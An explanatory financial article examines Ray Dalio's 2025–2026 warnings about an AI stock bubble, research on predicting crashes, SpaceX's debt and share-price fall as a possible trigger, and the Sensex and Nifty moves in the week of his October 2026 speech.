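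Central bankers are just as careful. Young reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in July that the risk of a sharp correction in share prices "remains high". This seems reasonable from an official who wants banks to prepare for a fall whenever it comes, but it doesn't help an investor predict when that will be.

### Has it burst already?

Some people thought the bubble had already burst. *Has the AI Bubble Burst Already?* in Barron's reported around March 2026 that an economist thought the S&P 500 had peaked, but the index set records in October.

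The article also shows why people can disagree about whether the bubble has already burst. The economist Higgins pointed out that technology shares had become cheaper relative to expected earnings than at any time since the pandemic. If a bubble means high valuations, it can deflate unnoticed by investors waiting for a crash, because share prices can stay flat or even rise as long as earnings grow faster.

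The AI critic Gary Marcus called the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI "peak bubble" in September 2025. By the time he wrote in *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) that the bubble looked to have "finally popped", Oracle's shares had fallen by about 61%. He was right about Oracle in 2025, but the wider market kept rising for another year. A warning about "AI" covers companies whose shares can move in opposite directions, so its author can usually find one that supports it.

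### Dalio's own warnings

Dalio had been comparing AI shares with earlier bubbles for almost two years before he spoke in Singapore. Benzinga's *Billionaire Investor Ray Dalio Sounds Alarm On Potential AI Stock Bubble* quotes his early 2025 comparison with 1998 or 1999. In November 2025 he put the bubble at "about 80%" of the euphoria before the crashes of 1929 and 2000, and in January 2026 he said it was in its "early stages", according to Bove's *Ray Dalio says AI is in 'the early stages of a bubble'* (2026). Turner's *Ray Dalio Warns AI Markets Near 1929 and 2000 Bubble Levels* (2026) reports his August warning. The table shows the S&P 500's closing level for each warning and how the index moved afterwards.

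| Date | What Dalio said | S&P 500 | Later move |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 27 January 2025 | "Very similar" to 1998 or 1999 | 6,012 | +30% by 7 October 2026 |
| 20 November 2025 | "About 80%" of 1929 or 2000 | 6,539 | +19% by 7 October 2026 |
| 5 January 2026 | "Early stages of a bubble" | 6,902 | +13% by 7 October 2026 |
| 3 June 2026 | Great technologies "produce bubbles" | about 7,370 (26 June) | +6% by 7 October 2026 |
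| Early August 2026 | Bubble territory, like 1929 and 2000 | – | Record high in early October |
| 22 September 2026 | "Devastating effects on many people" | – | Record high in early October |
| 7 October 2026 | "Close" to the bursting point | 7,808 | −2% by about 23 October |

In most of these warnings, Dalio did not claim that a fall was near, so they were not simply false alarms. On 20 November 2025 he told the television channel CNBC, "Don't sell just because there's a bubble" (Pringle, 2025). In the same interview he said that "a lot can go up before the bubble bursts", according to Roytburg. Investors who kept their shares did well over the next year.

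The descriptions are inconsistent about timing. A bubble that was 80% of the way to 1929 in November should not have been in its early stages in January. The comparison with 1998 or 1999 is also very imprecise, because the S&P 500 peaked in March 2000, about three months after the end of 1999 and 26 months after the start of 1998. Counted from January 2025, the equivalent peak could come any time from April 2025 to March 2027.

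Dalio's view of the trigger changed in October 2026. In November 2025 he named tight monetary policy as the usual cause of a burst and added that "we're not going to have that now". In January he still thought the Federal Reserve would probably favour low rates, which could inflate the bubble further. By October yields were at their highest in decades, and he said the bursting point was close. His reasoning was consistent, but he had not foreseen the rise in rates, and the reliability of his warning depended on his guess about where rates would go next.

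In June, Dalio warned of a particularly risky period for the United States beginning with the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Prokerala. This was the closest he came to giving a date, but the warning was about the country in general, and he did not say that AI shares would fall when the period began.

Dalio also made a testable long-term forecast in November 2025, when he said that shares bought at such prices tend to give "very low returns" over the next ten years. If "very low" means 2% a year before dividends, the S&P 500 would reach about 7,970 in November 2035. It was already at 7,808 in October 2026, so it would have to gain almost nothing over the next nine years. That has happened before, but it would take a crash or a very long stagnation.

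His worst forecast went wrong in the opposite way. In his 2017 book *Principles*, Dalio recalls that in the early 1980s he expected a debt crisis to cause a depression. Mexico defaulted in August 1982, which seemed to prove him right, and he repeated the prediction to Congress and on television. But the Federal Reserve eased policy, American shares hit bottom that same month, and a long boom followed. Dalio lost so much money that he had to lay off all his employees and borrow $4,000 from his father. He had correctly predicted that countries would default on their debts, but he was wrong about share prices.

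### What selling early costs

On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. Many people heard this as a warning, though he did not predict a crash. The S&P 500 closed at 744 that day. It rose 105% to a peak of 1,527 on 24 March 2000, then fell to a low of 777 on 9 October 2002.

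Suppose one investor kept $10,000 in the index, and another sold on the day of the speech and earned 4% a year on the cash. Without dividends, they would have had:

| Date | Kept the shares | Sold after the speech |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 December 1996 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 24 March 2000 | $20,500 | $11,400 |
| 9 October 2002 | $10,400 | $12,600 |

The seller was $9,100 behind at the peak but $2,200 ahead at the bottom, or about $1,200 ahead if the other investor had also earned 1.5% a year in dividends. So selling on the warning left the seller ahead only after almost six years, and the gain lasted only for someone who then bought back close to the bottom. A seller who stayed in cash until October 2007 would have been well behind again.

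If an investor sells early and the index then rises by a fraction g, the index has to fall by g/(1 + g) to return to the selling price. After a 25% rise it needs a 20% fall, and after a 100% rise it needs a 50% fall.

This is a problem for anyone who sold because of valuations. The Shiller price-earnings ratio, which compares share prices with average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, rose above 30 in December 2023 and has stayed there, according to INET. It counts only six such periods since 1871, including the dot-com boom and one just before the crash of 1929. But the S&P 500 rose by 64% between the end of December 2023 and 7 October 2026. It would have to fall by 39% to return to its earlier level, a bigger fall than Klement, Perkins or Capital Economics predicted. Even if the gloomiest of them is right, someone who sold at the end of 2023 would have done better to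 hold on, unless the interest on the cash made up the difference.

I/O Fund's *"Tech Bubble" Warnings Cost Investors a 550% Nasdaq-100 Run* makes a similar case with a chart of the ten years to 2026, marked with old headlines about technology bubbles. An investor who ignored them all would have turned $10,000 into more than $65,000, despite five falls of between 19% and 37%. The result depends heavily on the years chosen. A chart starting in March 2000 would show the Nasdaq Composite taking 15 years to regain its peak. I/O Fund also earns its money from technology investing, so it has a reason to prefer a decade in which technology stocks did well.

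### What research shows about predicting crashes

*Bubbles for Fama*, published in 2019 by the economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, is one of the best-known studies of the question. The title refers to Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. To test this, the three looked at American industries from 1926 to 2014 and picked out every case in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude shares that were only recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within the following two years.

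Of the 40 run-ups studied, 21 ended in a crash. The chance of a crash increased with the size of the rise, from about 20% when an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to about 80% at 150 points. Forecasters are therefore right to worry when they see a very steep rise.

Fama was also right that average returns after a run-up were not unusually low. If half of all run-ups were followed by a 40% fall and the other half by a 40% gain, someone who sold every time would avoid the losses but miss equally large gains. Even the industries that crashed usually kept rising first. On average, they gained around another 30% and peaked about half a year after passing the threshold.

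In the study, run-ups were more likely to end badly if prices were volatile or rising at an accelerating rate, or if companies were issuing a lot of new shares. The last of these fits Dalio's worry about new shares, though the study tested it on industries and he applies it to the whole market. Forty cases is also a small sample, and several belong to the same technology boom of the late 1990s, so the number of independent tests is even smaller.

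A more recent study used newspaper articles instead of prices. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that economists at Cambridge and London Business School had a language model read some 796,000 articles from 170 years of The Economist and score the relevant ones for signs of a bubble. They found that the press warns of bubbles far too often, but that a bubble was much more likely when the warnings became unusually intense. Their method gave a 94% probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash, and 97% for AI in September 2026.

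The 97% is the probability that a bubble existed. It doesn't predict when the bubble would burst, so it doesn't support Futurism's headline about it bursting "at this exact moment". Hindsight may also be a problem, since a language model that has read about the dot-com crash may find warning signs in a 1999 article that readers at the time would have missed. Unless the researchers prevented this, the method's record on past bubbles will overstate how well it can detect a new one.

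### Why the date stays unknown

A bubble can only last while investors are unsure when it will end. If they all knew that prices would collapse on 1 June, they would try to sell on 31 May, so prices would collapse then instead. Knowing that, they would try to sell on 30 May, and so on back to the present.

*Bubbles and Crashes*, a 2003 paper by Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier, builds a theory on this uncertainty. In its model, investors discover at different times that prices are too high, and none of them knows how many others have noticed. No investor can burst the bubble alone, and anyone who sells too early misses the remaining gains. So investors who know that prices are too high still keep their shares for a while. A public event can burst the bubble by prompting many of them to sell at once. Dalio's speech might have been such an event, but US shares barely moved that day.

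Some investors openly behave as the theory predicts. 卞 reports that Michael Novogratz, founder of the investment firm Galaxy Digital, called AI the biggest bubble of our lifetimes that same week but still thought investors should take part. Professional fund managers may have little choice. Klement and his colleague Francisca Reis joked in their November note that the best positions were "cash and the foetal positions", but most of their readers run share funds and cannot hold only cash. Clients also leave managers who fall behind. Julian Robertson, who had refused to buy expensive technology shares, closed his hedge fund Tiger Management in March 2000, the month the market peaked.

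Having several possible triggers also makes the date harder to guess. Suppose each of the six on Perkins's list had a 10% chance of bursting the bubble in any given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one doing so within a year would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, but the boom would still have a 28% chance of surviving two years and an 8% chance of surviving four. Even someone who knew these probabilities exactly could not name the year with confidence. In reality nobody knows them, and the triggers affect one another, since higher interest rates also make credit trouble more likely.

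The boom also improves the figures people use to judge it, because AI spending raises suppliers' profits. Those profits encourage investors to pay for more building. Advisor Perspectives' columnist gives this as a reason bubbles often last longer than sceptics expect. The sceptics then lose influence because they appear to have been wrong.

Perkins points out that the process can reverse without any cut in spending. If data-centre spending rises from $400 billion to $700 billion to $1 trillion and then stays there, the suppliers' sales grow by 75%, then 43%, then not at all. Investors who paid for fast growth would then have reason to sell, even though spending and sales were at a record high.

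## Could SpaceX be the trigger?

On 11 October 2026, four days after Dalio's speech, Jeremy Bowman of The Motley Fool asked whether SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, could burst the AI bubble. According to the article's summary, SpaceX was already piling up debt four months after its IPO. SpaceX fits Dalio's argument well because it had just raised more money from new shares than any company before it and was about to borrow heavily while interest rates were rising.

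### Why a rocket company counts as an AI company

SpaceX launches satellites and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. In February 2026 it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot and owned the social network X. It later bought Cursor, an AI coding tool. SpaceX gave one reason for combining rockets with AI in its *S-1* (2026), the document an American company files before an IPO. It argued that cheap launches and mass-produced satellites would let it put large amounts of AI computing into orbit.

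In 2026, though, the money came from data centres on the ground. SpaceX rents computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the AI segment, which SpaceX had renamed "Super Intelligence", took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter. That was more than half of the company's revenue and almost three times the second-quarter figure.

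Cory Johnson of Epistrophy Capital Research thinks SpaceX has capacity to rent out because Grok has not attracted enough users to need it, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). Tunguz, a venture investor, was more positive about Grok in August, noting that Grok 4.5 ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, a comparison of AI models, within six points of the leader. On either view, SpaceX's earnings looked more like those of a company renting out capacity than those of a successful AI developer.

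These are its results for the first three quarters of 2026, in billions of dollars:

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| Capital spending | 10.1 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| of which AI | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Net profit | −4.3 | −0.5 | 4.4 |

SpaceX's third-quarter profit was $4.4 billion, but its operations earned only $2.8 billion, so at least $1.6 billion came from something other than running the business. Subtracting capital spending from adjusted EBITDA, a measure of earnings before interest, tax and the falling value of equipment, gives a rough estimate of free cash flow. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026) puts adjusted EBITDA at $8.8 billion, which leaves a shortfall of about $11 billion for the quarter.

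### Was it piling up debt?

Much of the debt that SpaceX took on in June replaced older debt. X and xAI had borrowed at rates of up to 12.5%. Before the IPO, SpaceX paid off $17.5 billion of that debt with a temporary $20 billion "bridge" loan. Its 4.58% interest rate cut the yearly interest bill to around $900 million, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs*. But the loan would have come due in September 2027.

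SpaceX went public on 12 June and raised about $86 billion, at the time the largest IPO ever. On 23 June it sold $25 billion of bonds. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) asked why a company with that much new cash needed more. SpaceX was mainly refinancing existing debt. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* puts the new interest bill at $1.5 billion a year and presents this as a saving. The bill was lower than on the original debts of X and xAI, but seems to have been higher than on the bridge loan. In return, SpaceX no longer had to repay everything within 15 months.

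SpaceX reported $29.1 billion of debt as of the end of March. By the end of June, its debt and finance leases came to about $39.3 billion, according to the broker XTB, while SpaceX reported $100 billion of cash and securities. The company probably still had more cash and investments than debt when Bowman's article appeared.

On 6 October the Financial Times reported that SpaceX was in talks to borrow about $40 billion for Nvidia chips. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) summarises the terms as roughly $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of investment-grade debt, with the investment firm Apollo in the lead. Together with the June bonds, this would bring SpaceX's borrowing to $65 billion, about three-quarters of what the IPO had raised. So "piling up debt" reasonably described SpaceX's plans, though its balance sheet was still strong.

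*SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips* (Hoffman, 2026) placed SpaceX between mature giants such as Google and start-ups such as OpenAI. The giants have large profits from older businesses, and the start-ups can still raise money from private investors. SpaceX has some of both advantages, but its spending plans are closer to those of the giants.

### The share price

No other large AI company's shares have had such a bad start. SpaceX was reportedly aiming for a valuation of about $1.75 trillion at the IPO, which works out at somewhere between $135 and $140 a share. The price then moved as follows:

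| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| Mid-June | Peak above $200 |
| 24 June | About 25% below the peak |
| Early August | About half the peak, and below the IPO price |
| 20 October | About $146 |
| 10 November | $143.09 |
| 27 November, before trading opened | $127.44 |
| 4 December | About $132 |

The October figure comes from Musk's promise of a share to every child in America, which Gerut valued at $10.5 billion for 72 million children, or about $146 each. The late November price is from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026), and the December price follows from the percentage gain in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026).

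On 4 December, SpaceX was trading at least 34% below its June peak. Most of the decline came in the first eight weeks, well before Dalio spoke in Singapore.

### New shares and insider sales

An IPO could trigger a wider fall if investors sold other shares to pay for it. SpaceX's $86 billion IPO was huge for one company, but it equaled less than 0.15% of the US stock market, which was worth well over $60 trillion.

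The effect on prices can be larger than that. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), by the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, estimates that each dollar investors move into or out of the stock market changes its total value by about five dollars. One reason is that many funds have to keep a fixed share of their money in stocks, so few buyers step in when prices dip. If an IPO works like an outflow of the same size, SpaceX's would have lowered the market by about $430 billion, or 0.7%. The market often moves that much in a day. It would take several IPOs of that size close together to do serious harm, so there is more reason to worry about Anthropic and OpenAI joining SpaceX than about SpaceX alone.

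Insiders could sell far more than the company did. The IPO sold only about 5% of SpaceX to the public. Dividing the third-quarter profit by the reported earnings of 35 cents a share gives about 12.6 billion shares, so at $132 a share the company was worth roughly $1.7 trillion. If insiders sold another 5%, buyers would have to spend about $83 billion, nearly as much as the IPO raised.

The first test came in August, when the lock-up ended for some insiders. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 August that investors were bracing for volatile trading once these insiders could sell later that week. But the shares were higher in October than before the lock-up ended. Traders had known the date for months, and those who feared the insider sales had probably sold already.

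Musk's own shares are a bigger risk. Before the IPO, he agreed not to sell any until 2027. The IPO briefly made him the world's first trillionaire, though in Dalio's terms he had wealth and not money. Selling quickly would lower the price of his remaining shares, so he has a strong reason to sell slowly. The danger would be much greater if he needed cash quickly.

### Index funds

A new company normally waits some time to join an index, but Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* explains that a new Nasdaq rule would admit SpaceX to the Nasdaq-100 after only 15 trading days, in early July. Funds that track the index would then have to buy the shares whatever they cost. Basis Point Insight's *What SpaceX's IPO Tells Us About the AI Bubble* mentions a suggestion that rules were being relaxed so that index funds would buy SpaceX shares.

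If funds with $600 billion track the index and SpaceX gets a weight of 2%, the funds would buy $12 billion of SpaceX shares and sell $12 billion of shares in the other companies to pay for them. Because so few SpaceX shares were on the market, $12 billion is a large purchase, but it is a very small sale for companies worth tens of trillions of dollars together.

Index funds don't have to sell when SpaceX's price falls, though people often assume they do. If the price halves, SpaceX's weight in the index and the value of the fund's holding both drop by about half, so the fund still owns the right number of shares. In the example, the index loses 1%.

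Index funds have to sell shares when their investors withdraw money. If a collapse at SpaceX frightened people into withdrawing $60 billion, the funds would sell some of every stock they hold. Only $1.2 billion of the sales would be SpaceX shares, and the other $58.8 billion would be shares in companies that had no part in the collapse. This seems to be the most plausible way for index funds to spread a fall, but it depends on panic among ordinary investors, who have often held on in past sell-offs.

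Something like this may have happened on a small scale in June. *The Aftermath* (Ehsan, 2026), published by 24/7 Wall St. on 24 June, described a 25% fall in SpaceX shares. Other headlines on the site that day had SpaceX leading a "global tech wipeout" and the Nasdaq falling 3%. A strategist at the Danish bank Saxo blamed borrowed money and money moving in and out of index funds. Chipmakers such as Micron and AMD also fell sharply. But the main US indexes were at records by early October, so any wider fall SpaceX set off in June did not last.

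### A costly or failed bond sale

Bowman's summary suggests that SpaceX could affect other AI companies through its debt, and this route has the strongest evidence. Lenders compare borrowers, so if SpaceX offers 8% interest, they have little reason to lend to a similar company at 7%.

The news of the $40 billion loan moved prices. Lenders can insure against a company's failure to pay with a contract called a credit default swap. In June, insuring $1 million of SpaceX debt for five years cost about $11,000 a year. On 7 October, the day after the Financial Times report, it cost $19,400, according to 张's Chinese report for Wallstreetcn, *SpaceX债券遭抛售、CDS飙至新高，400亿借贷计划引发市场担忧*.

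Those prices imply a chance of default. If lenders would recover 40% of their money, then:

yearly chance of default ≈ yearly insurance cost / (1 − 0.4)

A price of 1.94% of the sum insured implies a chance of default of about 3.2% a year, or 15% over five years, up from about 9% in June. The true chance is probably lower, since sellers of the insurance want to be paid for taking the risk. Still, investors had become much more nervous about a company that had $100 billion in the bank that summer.

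The loan itself was expensive. *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported on 22 October that the lowest-rated part would cost about 8.3%, and a safer part, backed by chips, about 7.75%. *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that the top rate had risen to 8.75% four days later, compared with 6.65% for the costliest of the June bonds. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

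AI fears don't explain all of that premium. The 6.65% was probably the yield on the bonds due in 2056. These paid 1.75 points more than government bonds in June, so government bonds must have yielded about 4.9%. By 7 October the thirty-year government yield was about 5.67% and SpaceX's bonds paid 2.36 points more, or about 8.0%. Government bonds accounted for about 0.8 points of the 1.4-point rise. Lenders had become warier of other borrowers as well as SpaceX.

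Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs would probably object to separating the two. He thinks AI companies are pushing up government yields because they are willing to borrow at almost any rate. 董's *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！美国债市“挤爆了*, another Wallstreetcn report, quotes Privorotsky's warning that this crowding out could be enormous. In about a week, AI companies and their suppliers had lined up more than $150 billion of borrowing, including about a quarter by SpaceX and about $60 billion for a deal between the chipmaker Broadcom and Anthropic.

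The $40 billion is 0.5% of the $8 trillion market for highly rated US company debt, but about 6% of the $680 billion that companies had borrowed for advanced computing by October. The second comparison is more useful because most holders of old bonds are not looking to lend more, and the rate on new debt depends on the investors who are. Some of those investors also limit how much they lend to one industry. Steven Kohlenstein, a bond manager at T. Rowe Price, complained that the risks were increasingly concentrated in a small group of companies that all depended on the same boom.

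If the SpaceX loan raised the cost of all new AI borrowing by half a percentage point, another $680 billion of debt would carry an extra $3.4 billion of interest a year. The increase would matter mainly to weak borrowers such as CoreWeave, and a refusal to lend would hurt them more.

In posts on 25 October, reported in MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026), Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He also wrote that more than 200 neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power, faced ruin or takeover. Musk competes with these companies, so he may be exaggerating, but CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to distressed levels by 16 October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom*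 (2026). Prices that low mean investors see a serious risk of default.

Higher rates and doubts about AI were probably hurting SpaceX, CoreWeave, Oracle and Nvidia all at once, and CoreWeave was weaker than SpaceX. CoreWeave's bonds sank shortly after the news of the $40 billion loan, but the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had been rising since early September, and Nvidia's since July. If so, SpaceX was affected by the same pressures and didn't start them, although an extra $40 billion of borrowing would have made them worse.

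A downgrade could do more damage than an expensive loan. Rating agencies put SpaceX at BBB, two steps above junk, the grade for risky borrowers. Many insurers and bond funds have to limit how much junk debt they hold, so a two-step cut would force some of them to sell to a much smaller group of junk-bond buyers. When agencies downgraded Ford in March 2020, about $36 billion of its bonds became junk while markets were already in turmoil because of the pandemic. SpaceX has $25 billion of bonds from June and up to $30 billion of new investment-grade debt. But it is unlikely to lose two steps quickly, because it has large cash reserves and fast-growing revenue.

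### A loss of confidence

SpaceX might also burst the bubble if it fails to earn a return on its data centres, because seeing such a famous AI company fall short may make investors doubt the others. This could happen without a direct financial link between the companies, so a comparison of sizes cannot rule it out.

Something close to this already happened between June and August. SpaceX's shares fell by at least $100 each, cutting its market value by more than $1.2 trillion. That is more than all the public debt for AI that the Federal Reserve counted. Two months later, the indexes set records.

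One reason is that very few outsiders owned the shares. With about 5% of the company in public hands, outside investors lost perhaps $60 billion. Musk and other early owners lost the rest, all of it unrealized gains. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said none of the 40 clients he presented to reported owning SpaceX. That is a small, informal sample, but professional investors who never bought the shares had no losses to cover by selling other assets. As insiders sell during 2027, outsiders will own more of the company and would lose more from the same fall.

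SpaceX could also disappoint people by stopping its spending. Its $19.6 billion of capital spending in the third quarter was about an eighth of the combined total for SpaceX, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Alphabet and CoreWeave, using the latest figures for the other five. Losing such a large customer would hurt Nvidia, particularly since it also owns shares in SpaceX. But the other companies could buy some of the chips SpaceX would have bought, as long as they were still short of computing power.

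An AI downturn that began elsewhere could also hurt SpaceX. Its customers can cancel their computing contracts with 90 days' notice, according to The Primer Desk, an anonymous research site that cites the company's filings. If Anthropic or Google needed less capacity, SpaceX could lose much of its AI revenue within months and still owe the money for the chips.

### Earlier versions of the claim

An article suggested SpaceX as a possible trigger before Bowman did. In May, before the shares were on sale, it warned about a valuation of $2 trillion, at more than 100 times sales. That multiple was right, since first-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion comes to $18.8 billion a year, and $2 trillion is 106 times that.

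This warning about SpaceX has held up fairly well. With 12.6 billion shares, a $2 trillion valuation is about $159 a share, so someone who bought at that price had lost around 17% by 4 December. But the ratio has fallen sharply from 106. Revenue tripled in two quarters, and by December the company was worth about 28 times its yearly sales at the third-quarter rate. That is still very high, but a buyer who worried only about the earlier ratio would have missed how quickly sales could grow.

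*Did SpaceX puncture the AI bubble?* (Rapley, 2026), a July article for the British site UnHerd, makes a claim that is easier to test. At the time of the IPO, Rapley had suggested using SpaceX's share price as an indicator for the whole AI trade. If the price kept rising, AI might be entering its next phase, and if it fell, the bubble might have burst. By 13 July the price was more than 25% below its peak, the Nasdaq had been roughly flat for a month, and shares in most of the seven largest technology companies had been falling since about the start of June.

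SpaceX's share price was a misleading guide to the wider market. It kept falling until it had lost half of its peak value, but the Nasdaq Composite recovered to a record close on 5 October. Anyone who sold AI shares in July because of SpaceX would have missed that recovery.

Rapley also suggested a different cause. On the day of the IPO, the US government announced export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. It later lifted them, but he thought they had made foreign customers nervous about relying on American AI, and that some were switching to cheaper Chinese models. That would threaten AI companies' revenue whatever happened to SpaceX. Because both events happened on the same day, nobody can tell from the Nasdaq alone which one affected it.

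### Why SpaceX may be hard to break

About 48% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter came from satellites and rockets. Its connectivity business, mostly Starlink, made an operating profit of $2.37 billion, 85% of the company's total. CoreWeave has no comparable second source of profit. Starlink added 1.6 million subscribers, fewer than the 2.29 million analysts expected, but its revenue grew by 69% in a year.

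SpaceX can also afford its new debt. At about 8%, interest on the $40 billion is $3.2 billion a year, and the June bonds bring the total to $4.7 billion. Adjusted EBITDA was running at $35 billion a year. The new debt's rate is about two percentage points higher than in June, which adds only $0.8 billion a year.

SpaceX did find lenders. Investors placed up to $89 billion of orders for the June bonds, though Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX's Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026) reported that the company had to pay a relatively wide premium and faced more questions than it had from share buyers. In early October, talks over the $40 billion were at an early stage, and the deal was expected to close in 2027. Musk announced it less than three weeks later. Most of the debt is callable, so SpaceX can repay it early if rates fall. Shuli Ren, a Bloomberg columnist, had predicted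 that the market could absorb the loan if the banks structured it carefully, partly because the largest data-centre companies had sold no highly rated dollar bonds in September.

### The loans still to come

The better argument for Bowman's suspicion is how much SpaceX has yet to borrow. Its computing capacity was 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September. EconoTimes reported that Morgan Stanley expected more than 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and named financing as one of the limits on that growth. Nvidia chips for one gigawatt cost about $50 to $60 billion. SpaceX's own figures fit that price, since it spent $16.4 billion on AI in a quarter when its capacity grew by 0.3 gigawatts.

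Another 6.3 gigawatts would therefore cost $315 billion to $380 billion, mostly within 15 months. Even if SpaceX's earnings doubled, it would have to raise well over $200 billion from lenders or shareholders. That is around a third of what companies borrowed for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, and would be enough to affect other borrowers' interest rates.

Most analysts do not seem to expect spending on that scale so soon. Gerut cites forecasts collected by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that SpaceX will invest about $70 billion in 2026 and $197.4 billion in 2028, and that its debt will reach $350 billion in 2029. The 2026 forecast leaves about $22 billion for the last quarter, but Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* puts additional spending in that quarter at up to $40 billion. Musk said the chips from the new loan would arrive in the first half of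 2027 and would not be a major factor before then. Either Morgan Stanley's capacity forecast is too high, the spending forecasts are too low, or SpaceX will find cheaper chips.

S&P Global (2026) reported in August that SpaceX's management was still aiming for revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by the end of 2026. The third-quarter rate was $58 billion, so revenue would have to grow by 71%. If SpaceX meets the target, its next loan should be easier to sell. If it misses badly, it will probably have to ask lenders for more money just as Musk becomes free to sell his shares.

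## Why did the Sensex and Nifty fall in the week of the warning?

The Sensex and Nifty fell on the day of Dalio's speech and again the next day, most likely because India's central bank had raised interest rates and the price of oil then jumped. Dalio's warning probably had little effect. Both indexes still ended the week higher, after eight weeks of losses.

### The week day by day

Indian shares were falling well before Dalio spoke. On 29 September the Sensex and Nifty hit six-month lows, with Brent crude, the main international oil price, above $107 a barrel and the ten-year US bond yield at 5.25%, according to Business Today's *5 reasons why market is down today* (2026). Two days later, Moneycontrol Hindi's *Stock Market Crash* (2026) reported that the Nifty had fallen for an eighth week in a row, its longest losing streak in 25 years.

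| October 2026 | Sensex close | Change in points | Nifty close |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Thursday 1 | about 71,910 | – | about 22,420 |
| Tuesday 6 | about 73,070 | about +1,160 in two days | – |
| Wednesday 7 | 72,638.70 | −429 | 22,603.05 |
| Thursday 8 | 71,593.24 | −1,045.46 | 22,231.80 |
| Friday 9 | 72,472.33 | +879.09 | 22,520.45 |
| Monday 12 | 71,924.68 | −547.65 | 22,363.35 |

The levels for 1 and 6 October are worked back from later changes. Friday 2 October was a public holiday.

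Both indexes rose on Monday and Tuesday. On Wednesday the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, raised its repo rate, the rate it charges banks for short-term loans, by 0.25 percentage points to 5.50%. It also changed its official stance from neutral to "calibrated tightening", a signal that investors should expect further increases and no cuts. The Sensex lost 0.6%.

On Thursday Brent crude rose 4.25% to $104.5 a barrel because tension in the Middle East made traders worry about tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. The Sensex fell 1.44% to its lowest close in more than two and a half years, and the Nifty fell 1.64%.

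The indices recovered most of that loss a day later. Malik (2026), in *Sensex, Nifty Rebound Over 1% on IT Surge, Easing Oil Prices*, attributes the rebound to cheaper oil and a rally in technology companies, especially Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company. President Trump had also said that the United States would not take military action against Iran before the November midterms. IANS's *Sensex, Nifty snap eight-week losing streak as crude subsides* (2026) reports weekly gains of 0.78% for the Sensex and 0.44% for the Nifty.

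Shares fell again on Monday 12 October, leaving the Sensex within 20 points of its level on 1 October. Business Today's *Nifty may fall another 5%* (2026) reports a stockbroker's worries that day, including possible American tariffs over Russian oil.

### How big was the fall?

Several outlets reported a loss of Rs 10.42 lakh crore for 8 October. A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million, so a lakh crore is one trillion. The reported loss is therefore Rs 10.42 trillion, or about $108 billion at that week's exchange rate of roughly 97 rupees to the dollar.

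Such figures measure market value, so in Dalio's terms the owners lost wealth and not money.

The Rs 10.42 lakh crore also seems to be a figure from before the close. Yadav (2026), in *Sensex Crashes 1,230 Points, ₹10.42 Lakh Crore Wiped Out*, gave it alongside index levels from 3:08 p.m., 22 minutes before trading ended, and added a note that these were not closing levels. An hour and a half after the close, Bhardwaj (2026), in *Market bloodbath*, put the same figure next to the closing levels. The Sensex had recovered by nearly 200 points in between:

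| Time on 8 October | Sensex | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opening | 72,668 | +29 |
| Around noon | 71,775.62 | −863 |
| 2:30 p.m. | 71,491.12 | −1,147.58 |
| 3:08 p.m. | 71,408.31 | −1,230.39 |
| Lowest point | 71,327.75 | −1,310.95 |
| Close | 71,593.24 | −1,045.46 |

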